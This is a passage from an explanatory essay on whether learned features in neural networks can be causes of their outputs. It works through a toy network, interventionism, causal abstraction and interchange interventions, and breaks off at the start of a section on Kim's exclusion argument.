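# Whether Learned Features of Neural Networks Can Cause Their Outputs

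## What a learned feature is and what it would take for one to be a cause

A learned feature is an internal unit of an artificial neural network that researchers pair with a concept, such as brain science, insecure computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge. Features are the basic units of explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by examining the computation inside it. These explanations are mostly causal in form. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and wrote that these features "both respond to and behaviorally cause abstract behaviors".

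Whether that can be literally true depends on what sort of thing a feature is. A stone can break a window, but it is much less clear that a direction in a space of numbers, or a pattern that recurs across thousands of separate computations, can cause anything. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, such as whether a belief moves an arm or only the underlying brain state does, and whether a symphony can move an audience or only a performance can. Most of that literature is about minds, music and novels, so its arguments apply to neural networks by extension.

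### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network converts its input, such as a text or an image, into a list of numbers, then transforms that list in a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule (for example, setting every negative number to zero) and passes on the new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called that layer's activation. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

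In modern language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the input's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Real models hold thousands of numbers in each such list, but a toy network with two is enough for most of the puzzles about causation. Suppose that it takes in a passage of text and answers whether the passage mentions a bridge. Its early layers turn the passage into a hidden activation h = (h1, h2), "hidden" meaning only that it is neither the input nor the output. The last layer then computes

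f = 0.6h1 + 0.8h2

and the answer is "yes" when f is above 3 and "no" otherwise. The pair v = (0.6, 0.8) is the feature direction. If h is a point on a sheet of paper and v is an arrow of length 1, then f measures how far h reaches along the arrow, which mathematicians call the projection of h onto v. This number f is the feature value. (Many papers call it the feature's "activation", which invites confusion with the whole list.)

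One passage produces h = (3, 4), so f is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Another produces h = (5, 2.5), so f is 3 + 2 = 5. The answer is "yes" both times. The two activations differ by (2, −1.5), which is at right angles to v and so changes the feature value by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A third passage produces h = (4, 0.5). Its h1 is larger than the first passage's, but f is only 2.8 and the answer is "no". So neither h1 nor h2 alone determines the answer, and many different activations lead to the same answer.

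### How training produces features

Training produces the 0.6 and the 0.8 without anyone choosing them. It begins with random weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats this with more examples. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Any features in the finished network are by-products of reducing error, and researchers have to find them afterwards.

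Researchers have watched some of this happen. In image networks, early layers come to detect edges, while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. In language models, attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, start out interchangeable and then develop different functions. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. An induction head completes repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", for example, it uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability of C. No engineer wrote a rule for this copying. In the models that Olsson's team examined, the heads formed during a narrow stretch of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before then, the models' predictions followed token frequencies and did not benefit from the earlier "A B".

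The parts of a trained network therefore come without labels, unlike the parts of a car, so the researcher has to decide what to count as a part. There are three usual candidates.

### Neurons, directions and units of a sparse autoencoder

The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which supplies one number in a layer's list. According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron would correspond to the concept blue if its number were large whenever the word "blue" came up and near zero otherwise, and if changing that number from outside shifted the outputs towards or away from blue things. Many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things instead, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) cited one in the image network Inception v1 that was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

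One popular explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features in a layer than the layer has numbers. A space can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but a space of several thousand dimensions has far more directions that are *nearly* at right angles, so each can serve as a feature with only slight interference from the rest. On this hypothesis, each neuron helps encode many features, and the natural unit is a direction, like v in the toy network. A single neuron is a special case, since h1 is the feature value for the direction (1, 0).

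Whether that case deserves special treatment depends on the part of the network. In the blocks that contain a language model's neurons, the nonlinear rule acts on each number separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation. Nothing singles out an axis this way in the residual stream, so a direction that combines several axes is as good a candidate for a feature as one that lies along a single axis. Barez and colleagues caution that some concepts seem to correspond to curved surfaces or to several interacting directions. They also caution that finding one direction that controls, say, whether a model refuses a request does not establish that it is the only structure involved in refusal.

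The remaining candidate is a unit of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in order to break each activation into a few recognisable pieces. Its first half, the encoder, computes a long list of feature values from an activation x. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, each f is the corresponding non-negative feature value, and b is a fixed offset. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most of the values to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Researchers then label a unit by looking at the texts on which it has a high value.

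Templeton and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million units. In each, fewer than 300 units were active on a given token on average, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the units in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of its units, and its highest values fall almost entirely on references to the bridge. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text.

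The toy network's last layer computes f on the way to its answer, but Claude 3 Sonnet normally runs without a sparse autoencoder attached, and none of its components has to compute the number that the researchers call the feature value. This matters for causation because a value the autoencoder measures is not automatically part of the model. The number may still describe something in the activation that later layers are sensitive to, but showing that it does takes further evidence.

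Partly for this reason, some researchers have gone back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron values on each pass through an open language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in another model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs also make more sense when one looks at what they contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active on a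 prompt about password cracking and on one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

Researchers disagree about which of these units a network really computes with, and if anything can settle the dispute, intervention experiments can. The puzzle about causation arises for all of these units. A neuron, for example, can have the same value in two runs whose activations otherwise differ, just as f has the same value for (3, 4) and (5, 2.5).

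### Features of the input and features of the network

The word "feature" has an older use in traditional machine learning, where, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out, it means an attribute of the input data, such as a patient's age in a medical table. Interpretability researchers officially use it for something internal to the model, but in practice they switch between the two meanings. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In one influential paper, Olah and colleagues wrote that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", which places features inside the network, but also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which treats them as parts of the dog. A later paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but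 in places also uses it for curve detectors and directions in activation space.

Researchers still define "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in the space of activations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and uses separate terms for the direction that encodes the pattern and the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present.

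Confusing input features with internal units can lead to serious mistakes about causes. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature caused the model to mention San Francisco" is easy to accept if the feature is a property of the prompt, because someone typed the name of the bridge and the reply would have been different otherwise. But that doesn't show whether an internal unit caused anything.

Philosophers of mind mark this distinction with two terms, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends to interpretability researchers. The *vehicle* is the internal state that represents something. The *content* is the object, property or state of affairs outside the system that the vehicle represents. The ink on a map is a vehicle, and the coastline it depicts is its content. In the toy network, the vehicle is the hidden activation's having a feature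 value above 3, and the content is that the passage mentions a bridge.

A vehicle can be active when the thing it supposedly represents is absent. Templeton and colleagues found, for example, that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other bridges and on other San Francisco landmarks. One could also know everything about a vehicle's role in the network's arithmetic without knowing what it represents. Williams and colleagues hold that vehicles do the causing, by interacting with one another and eventually generating behaviour, while the content "makes sense of" that activity. Whether content has any effects of its own is a separate and harder question. Most of the dispute about features as causes concerns vehicles, so "feature" is best kept for the internal unit and "input feature" for the property of the input.

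### Four things that "the feature" could name

Even with the input set aside, the word remains ambiguous. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list neurons, directions, autoencoder units and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour) among the things that the field calls features. Those are rival answers to the question of which unit to pick. There is a second ambiguity that remains after one has picked. In the toy network, "the feature" could be any of these:

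- The direction v = (0.6, 0.8), considered as a mathematical object. It is a pair of numbers, and it would be the same pair if nobody had ever built the network.
- The stored weights that read or write the feature. The last layer holds a 0.6 and a 0.8 in computer memory and "reads" the feature by multiplying with them. Weights in earlier layers "write" it, in that they fix how far a given passage pushes h along v. In a language model, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron writes by adding a fixed stored list of numbers, scaled by the neuron's own value, to the residual stream.
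- The property of having f above 3. The activations (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both have it, and (4, 0.5) lacks it.
- The instance of that property in one run, for example the fact that f was above 3 when the network processed one particular passage at noon on Tuesday.

These four candidates may well get different verdicts. Someone who thinks that numbers never cause anything has a reason to deny that v caused the answer "yes". That reason does not apply to the weights, which are physical states of a memory chip, and damaging the chip changes the answers. But the weights are the same whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so they do not explain why this passage got a "yes" and another did not. The property of having f above 3 does distinguish the two cases, but it is repeatable and has no particular location, which makes it an odd candidate for a cause. The instance has a date and a place and is absent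 from the runs that end in "no", so it initially seems the best candidate of the four. However, the hidden activation in the first run was (3, 4), and that alone guarantees both that f is above 3 and that the answer is "yes". If the instance is just that activation, described less precisely, then it causes whatever the activation causes. If it is something further, it is unclear what it contributes to causing the answer.

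### Events, instances and two ways of mattering

In metaphysics, an *event* is something that happens at a particular time, such as the throwing of a stone or one layer's activation in one run. On the usual view, causes and effects are events. When we say that a stone broke a window, the cause on this view is the throw, and the stone is involved because it took part in the throw.

A *type* is something that can recur, and an *instance* is one occurrence of it at a particular time. Beethoven's Fifth is a type, and last night's performance of it is an instance. An *abstract object* is usually taken to have no location in space or time. Numbers are the standard example, and many philosophers count types as abstract too. The direction v is an abstract object if anything is. The property of having f above 3 resembles a type because it recurs from run to run, but whether it is abstract in the way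 the number 3 is is debatable.

The most important distinction is between causal efficacy and causal relevance. Something is *causally efficacious* if it produces the effect itself. It is *causally relevant* if it figures in a correct causal explanation of the effect, whether or not it produces the effect. Suppose a fuse melts at any current above 13 amps, and a current of 20 amps melts it. "It melted because the current was above 13 amps" is a correct explanation, and for many purposes a better one than citing the 20 amps, because 18 would also have melted it. But arguably it was the 20-amp current that heated the wire, not the fact that the current was above 13 amps.

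The same distinction applies to the toy network. Hardly anyone would deny that f's being above 3 is causally relevant to the answer "yes", but people disagree about whether it is efficacious.

Definitions of "feature" can hide this. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be predictive of a concept's presence or expression and "causally relevant" to it. Anthropic (2025) similarly describes features as building blocks that the model uses in its computations. Such definitions make features causally relevant by definition, so the difficulty is in showing that a given neuron or direction qualifies as a feature. For Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, a feature is a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart) of the space of a layer's possibly transformed activations, and it takes further evidence to show whether it means anything. Even an arbitrary direction that no later layer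 uses would count. The geometric definition is the safer starting point here because it leaves the causal question open. But even the more demanding definitions require only causal relevance, and a feature could satisfy them without producing anything.

There are four main positions on what, if anything, a feature contributes to a network's output. All four are consistent with every number in the toy network, but they differ on what can be called a cause of the output.

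- Features are causes because changing them changes outputs. Supporters can appeal to causal abstraction, a relation that holds between a detailed causal model and a simpler one when matching interventions on the two have matching results.
- Only the underlying activations do the causal work: the activation (3, 4) was already sufficient for the answer "yes", which leaves the feature nothing to add.
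- Features are abstract objects that cause through their instances, much as a symphony might move an audience through a performance, provided that the right theory of events lets an abstract object take part in one.
- Features explain outputs without producing them, so that they are causally relevant but not causally efficacious.

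## The view that features are causes because changing them changes outputs

Most interpretability researchers assume the first of these positions, that a feature is a cause of the output if changing its value and letting the rest of the network run as usual produces a different output. Medical researchers use the same standard when they change the dose of a drug and see blood pressure fall. After a well-run trial, few people question whether the dose caused the fall or only the individual molecules did.

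The philosophical theory behind this standard is interventionism. James Woodward published its best-known version in 2003 and surveys the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*. Roughly, X causes Y if some proper intervention on X would change Y. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, or even be able to. For example, friction between continental plates can cause an earthquake even though no one can move the plates.

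### What makes an intervention proper

A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one on, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Using one's hand is not enough of a safeguard, though. An experimenter might watch the air pressure and set the needle to match it, and then the needle would still go with the weather. Or a useless drug might seem to work because the act of giving it has a placebo effect. To rule out such cases, Woodward requires an intervention on X, with respect to a possible effect Y, to meet four conditions:

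- It sets the value of X.
- It cuts X off from whatever normally determines X.
- It affects Y, if at all, only by way of X. (The placebo case fails here.)
- It is uncorrelated with any other cause of Y. (The experimenter who watches the air pressure fails here.)

These conditions are hard to meet with patients but much easier with networks, because a program can pause a run at one layer, overwrite the activation and let the later layers continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only the available computing power limits such experiments, whereas neuroscientists can only imagine having this much access to a brain.

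Interventionists describe causes as variables because an intervention changes something from one value to another. When they call the current in a fuse a cause of its melting, they mean that the fuse would have stayed intact at some other current. The variable is only a way to represent these alternatives, and in a particular case the cause is the state or event that its value represents.

This narrows what "the feature" could be in the toy network. The direction v is the same in every run, so it cannot explain a difference between two runs of the same network. The feature value f does vary, and an interventionist could count the fact that it is 5 rather than 1.4 as a cause.

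Some quantities fail this test. On Woodward's reading, "if an intervention set X to this value, Y would follow" is true only if Y follows however one sets X to that value, at least within the circumstances the model is meant for. "If f were above 3, the answer would be 'yes'" meets this standard. A similar claim about the activation's length, meaning its distance from (0, 0), fails. The activations (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both have lengths above 4 and lead to "yes", but (4, 0.5) also has a length just above 4 and leads to "no". So "if the length were above 4, the answer would be 'yes'" is false, even though it fits the first two passages.

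Woodward defines X as a *direct* cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the set stays fixed.

### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

The claim that the bridge feature made the network answer "yes" means more than that the answer depends on f. It also suggests that the network works like a simpler process with a step that registers whether the passage mentions a bridge. Researchers make this idea precise with causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) covers most fully.

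A causal model, in their sense, is a set of variables together with a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model with a great many variables. The simplest kind of intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. Let L be a detailed, low-level model and H a simpler, high-level one. Let τ be a map that translates complete states of L into states of H, and let ω be a map that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

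τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where Run(L, i) is the state that L ends up in under the intervention i. In words, there are two ways to find out what an intervention does. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the simple model instead. The equation requires both to give the same result every time.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this alone does not specify where in the network each high-level variable is. A *constructive abstraction* adds that information by assigning each high-level variable a non-overlapping group of low-level variables and a rule for translating the group's values into the high-level variable's value. Low-level variables that belong to no group are left out.

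Because f depends on both h1 and h2, no single neuron in the toy network can represent it, so we first need to describe the activation in rotated coordinates. Let g = −0.8h1 + 0.6h2, which measures h along the direction at right angles to v. We can calculate (h1, h2) from (f, g) and vice versa, so no information is lost. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this kind of redescription a *bijective translation*. We can then drop g and sort the values of f into two bins, above 3 and not above 3. This leaves a model with three variables: the passage, a variable B that is 1 if the passage mentions a bridge and 0 if it doesn't, and the answer. If the toy network never makes a mistake, this small model is an exact abstraction of it.

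### Swapping part of one run into another

The standard test of such a match is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, then reruns it on the base with some internal quantity set to the value it had in the source run.

Suppose that the base passage produces h = (3, 4), so f = 5 and the answer is "yes". The source passage produces h = (1, 1), so f = 1.4 and the answer is "no". To swap in only the part along v, the researcher moves the base activation along v until its feature value is 1.4:

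(3, 4) + (1.4 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3 − 2.16, 4 − 2.88) = (0.84, 1.12)

The last layer now computes f = 1.4 and outputs "no". To swap in only the perpendicular part, the researcher keeps the feature value f at 5 and changes g from 0 to −0.2, which gives (3.16, 3.88). The last layer still outputs "yes".

| Run | h | f | g | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Source | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.2 | no |
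| Base with f from the source | (0.84, 1.12) | 1.4 | 0 | no |
| Base with g from the source | (3.16, 3.88) | 5 | −0.2 | yes |

The simple model predicts both results. Setting B to 0, its value in the source run, changes the answer to "no", and g does not appear in the simple model.

A single pair of runs can be misleading. Swapping only the neuron h2 into the same base gives (3, 1), with f = 2.6 and the answer "no", so h2 looks as good a candidate as f in this test. But it fails with other sources. For example, a passage with h = (0.5, 3) has f = 2.7 and gets a "no", but putting its h2 into the base gives (3, 3), with f = 4.2 and the answer "yes". Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

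Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that follows an algorithm exactly. The task, called hierarchical equality, is to decide whether two pairs of shapes either both match or both fail to match. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. They set the network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, with one group of neurons for each comparison. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and the network gave the same output as the algorithm for every combination of a base input with one source input (6,561 combinations) or two (531,441).

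In a network that had learned this task from examples, however, Geiger's group found no separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. The match appeared only after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. A program can search for the right rotation using *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers still use this method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses a version of it to locate variables in a Llama language model.

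### When a network implements a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these tools to explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation, an old question in the philosophy of mind. They propose that a system implements a computation if the computation, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The translation has to come from a suitable class, such as rotations, and they leave open which classes are suitable.

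The account also covers representation. The internal state that corresponds to a high-level variable like B plays the same part in the network that B plays in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the state can get its content from this role, assuming that the inputs and outputs already have theirs. Their three criteria for representation are that the state carries information about the thing it represents, that the system uses that information for its task, and that the state can misrepresent. In the toy network, f carries information about bridges and the last layer uses it. If we drop the assumption that the network never errs, a passage about dental bridges might push f above 3, which would be a misrepresentation.

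This is about the strongest case for features as causes. It specifies where in the network to make each change and what the result should be, and it can fail on any single swap, so it is much stronger than showing only that some change altered the output.

### Almost any algorithm fits if the maps are free

Everything now depends on which translations count as suitable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any translation is allowed, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

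- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in the right order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models and prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with random initial weights.

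The toy network shows how the proof works. An absurd algorithm for its task could first check whether the passage has an even number of letters and store the result as E. It would then compute a second value, Q, directly from the passage. Q is true if "mentions a bridge" and "has an even number of letters" are both true or both false. The algorithm answers "yes" if E and Q match. This always gives the right answer, although counting letters doesn't help with the task. An interchange intervention on E would flip the answer whenever one of the base and source passages has an even number of letters and the other has an odd number.

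If the toy network meets the five assumptions, some translation makes it match the absurd algorithm, even though nobody would say the network works that way. The translation is in effect a huge lookup table that turns each activation into two numbers. Either number is enough to identify the passage, so E can be read off the first. A swap combines the first number from one passage with the second number from another, and no real passage produces that combination. The builder of the translation can therefore choose which activation the combination stands for, and picks one that makes the last layer give the answer the absurd algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations, because the real inputs occupy only countably many points in a continuous space.

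The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether one could be found. They trained small networks on hierarchical equality and compared rotations with flexible non-linear maps, which were also neural networks. The match to the sensible algorithm got much worse in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in every layer with the non-linear maps. They then applied their most complex map to untrained networks with random weights and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

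Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, *randomly initialised* models of all four sizes matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy. The two smaller models matched it less well after training.

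These random models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, because they can't do the task. The experiments therefore go beyond the theorem by showing that a flexible enough map can supply an ability the network lacks. A high score could reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does.

Such maps are not always easy to learn. For a third hierarchical-equality algorithm, which simply copies its first input into an intermediate variable, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but their argument applies mainly to this algorithm, since the maps for the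 others were learnable enough to be worrying.

### Limiting the maps and testing new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The Pythia results give this some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, its match under a linear map rose roughly in line with its task performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. Under an eight-layer non-linear map, the match was near perfect throughout training, so it couldn't be used to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

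The restriction to linear maps is harder to justify. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map captures, so the restriction would sometimes hide real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no clear case of a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but their observation covers only the models studied so far. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more informative, but admit that they cannot justify it formally.

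The restriction is also hard to justify on interventionist grounds, because interventionism is about what would happen under interventions, and the contrived maps predict this correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, on a minimal interventionist view, even a contrived match counts as an implementation because it gives perfect control over the network. They deny only that every implementation makes a good explanation.

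They judge an explanation by whether it holds up on new inputs. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces because she compares within pairs and then across them, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. A lookup table gives no basis for such a prediction. Sutter and colleagues' data support this, but only when the test is demanding. Their maps for the random language models worked on sentences not seen in training, as long as the names were familiar. When the test sentences contained only new names, they could find no map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

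In this experiment, new inputs separated the trained model from the untrained one even with non-linear maps allowed. But the random models passed an easy version of the test and failed a harder one, so the result depends on how far the new inputs differ from the old. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines which inputs an abstraction works for, instead of whether it works on average. The method sorts inputs into groups within which swapping inputs gives the predicted results, then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

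This reply is of limited help to the view that features are causes. We can use generalisation to decide which features are worth citing, but on this view the others still count as causes, because the random model's output did change when the researchers changed the contrived quantity. An interventionist who adds nothing further has to say that networks contain a huge number of causes, most of which no one would want to call features.

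### Two models that agree only on the inputs tested

A post on the forum LessWrong, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, shows that a match can go wrong even with very simple maps. Suppose a model has two inputs, X1 and X2, each either 0 or 1. An intermediate variable X3 copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

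In a simpler model, Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3, each by copying. Y2 corresponds to X3, Y3 to the output, and Y1 to X2, the input that has no effect. This model passes every test, because it gives the right output for both inputs, and setting Y2 to 0 or 1 has the same result as setting X3 to 0 or 1. Yet it wrongly represents X2 as a cause of the output. The mistake appears only with an input like (1, 0), for which the simpler model predicts 0 and the real output is 1.

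Something similar could easily happen with a real feature. If the test passages that mention a bridge are exactly the ones that mention a river, the results of swaps along v will fit "the network registers rivers" as well as they fit "the network registers bridges".

One commenter proposed adding a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when X1 = X2". The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation right, since even on (0, 0) and (1, 1) the output comes from X1. The reply seems correct, but it is more an objection to the test than to interventionism. Woodward's theory correctly implies that X2 does not cause the output, because changing X2 while X1 stays fixed would not change the output. The test never varied the two inputs separately, so it could not show this. Successful swaps are therefore evidence about what a feature does only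 to the extent that they include swaps that could have failed if the explanation were wrong.

### Whether dependence is enough

If the map is simple, the match holds for new inputs, and the researchers have varied the likely confounders separately, they have shown that the output depends on the feature. This dependence makes the feature causally relevant, but it does not settle whether the feature is also efficacious, and so *produces* the output.

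The formal theory is about dependence. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first, with all else fixed, can change what the second variable's function returns. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the arrows in their diagrams stand for functional dependence, and that implementation is a relation between two causal models, both of which are abstract objects. A claim about a physical computer needs the further premise that one of these models describes the computer correctly.

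This kind of dependence also varies with the choice of variables. When f and g are used to describe the activation, the toy network's answer doesn't depend on g. But h1 and g describe the activation just as completely. Lowering g from 0 to −1.8 while holding h1 at 3 moves the activation from (3, 4) to (3, 1), which lowers f to 2.6 and changes the answer to "no". So g is a direct cause of the answer relative to h1 and g but not relative to f and g, even though the network is the same.

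Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit with the same peculiarity. It solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No later step uses D1, so changing it while D2 stays fixed has no effect. But one can redescribe the circuit by replacing D2 with a variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 agree, which records whether the second pair matches. If one now changes D1 and keeps the new variable fixed, D2 has to change too, and so does the output. In this description the circuit follows the sensible two-step algorithm, and D1 is a cause. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that the circuit does not really work like that, and attribute it to our standards for good explanations. Someone who cares about what produces the output will say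 instead that D1 plays no part in producing it, and that the redescription hides this.

An interventionist can answer that "production" is a vague word for dependence that we find easy to picture, and that nobody has given a test for it that works across physics, medicine and computing. The choice of variables in the toy network need not be arbitrary, since the last layer computes f, which is a good reason to prefer f to g. But we learn this by reading the weights, and could not have learned it from the swaps alone. This reason may not be available for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, because the network need not compute that unit.

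Even for f, every intervention in the table was also an intervention on h1 and h2, because f cannot be changed any other way. If h1, h2 and f are put into one set of variables, testing whether f is a direct cause under Woodward's definition would mean changing f while holding h1 and h2 fixed, which is mathematically impossible. The experiments therefore cannot show that f contributes anything beyond what the two neurons already do, which is where the exclusion argument begins.

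## The view that only the underlying activations do the causal work

The activation (3, 4) is sufficient for the toy network's answer, so a natural conclusion is that the activation alone causes the answer and f only describes the activation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a similar thought about minds and brains into the exclusion argument. Kim did not apply it to neural networks, but each premise has a counterpart there.

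### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's opponents believe that a desire can move an arm, and also that a desire is something different from the brain state it depends on. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, argues that anyone who accepts all of the following claims has to give up the idea that mental properties cause anything:

- Mental life depends wholly on what happens in the body. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. In the toy network, f depends on h in the same way, since two runs with the same h cannot differ in f.
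- The physical level is causally complete: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time. The counterpart in the network is that h is sufficient for the answer, given the last layer's weights.
- If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else at that time is also a cause of it, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
- Mental properties are not identical to physical properties. Likewise, having a feature value of 5 is not the same property as being the activation (3, 4), because (5, 2.5) also has a feature value of 5.

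An effect is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, a house burns down because a lit match drops into the garbage just as lightning strikes. The match and the lightning are independent, and either would have been enough. The exception doesn't cover f and h, because f is not independent of h.

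Suppose that a passage produces h = (3, 4) and the answer "yes", and that f's being 5 was a cause of that answer. The activation h was already sufficient for the answer, so we must reject either h or f as a cause. Kim argues that we can't reject the lower-level cause. If we rejected h, the completeness of the lower level would require another lower-level cause of the answer, and we would face the same choice again. So h, not f, caused the answer.

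In Kim's own version, one mental state supposedly causes another, which makes the argument relevant to circuit diagrams, where researchers draw arrows from one feature to a feature in a later layer. Kim holds that one can bring about a higher-level state only by bringing about something it depends on. To get rid of a headache, for instance, one has to change something in the brain. So an early feature could switch on a later one only by producing the later layer's activation, and the earlier layer's activation is already sufficient for that. The only causal chain left runs from activation to activation. Kim compares the mental states that depend on such a chain to the successive shadows of a moving car, which follow one another reliably although no shadow produces the next.

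The comparison with shadows isn't perfect. If someone erases one shadow with a lamp, the next still appears a moment later, but if someone lowers f from 5 to 1.4, the answer changes. This shows only that the answer depends on f, whereas the exclusion argument is about production, which Kim regards as a stronger relation in many ways.

### Why a summary cannot cause its own data

A related argument from machine learning concerns models that describe data x, such as images, with a shorter list of hidden numbers z, called latent variables. On this argument, z cannot cause x, though people often call z the causes of x, because z is only a summary of x. Many different images can have the same z, and z describes an image at the moment the image exists, whereas a cause has to come before its effect. At most, z at one moment causes z at a later moment, and even that is a loose description of the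 underlying physical process.

The part about timing is correct. In the toy network, f summarises h, so f did not cause h. But researchers who call f a cause usually mean that it causes the *answer*, which comes later. Denying that requires the further claim that only the underlying physical process really causes anything, which the exclusion argument is meant to establish.

The term "latent variable" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a number inside the model or the thing in the world that the number represents. If z stands for the position of a ball in front of a camera, then the pixels were caused by the ball being there a moment earlier, not by the number inside the model.

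### When the feature is a fact about the activation

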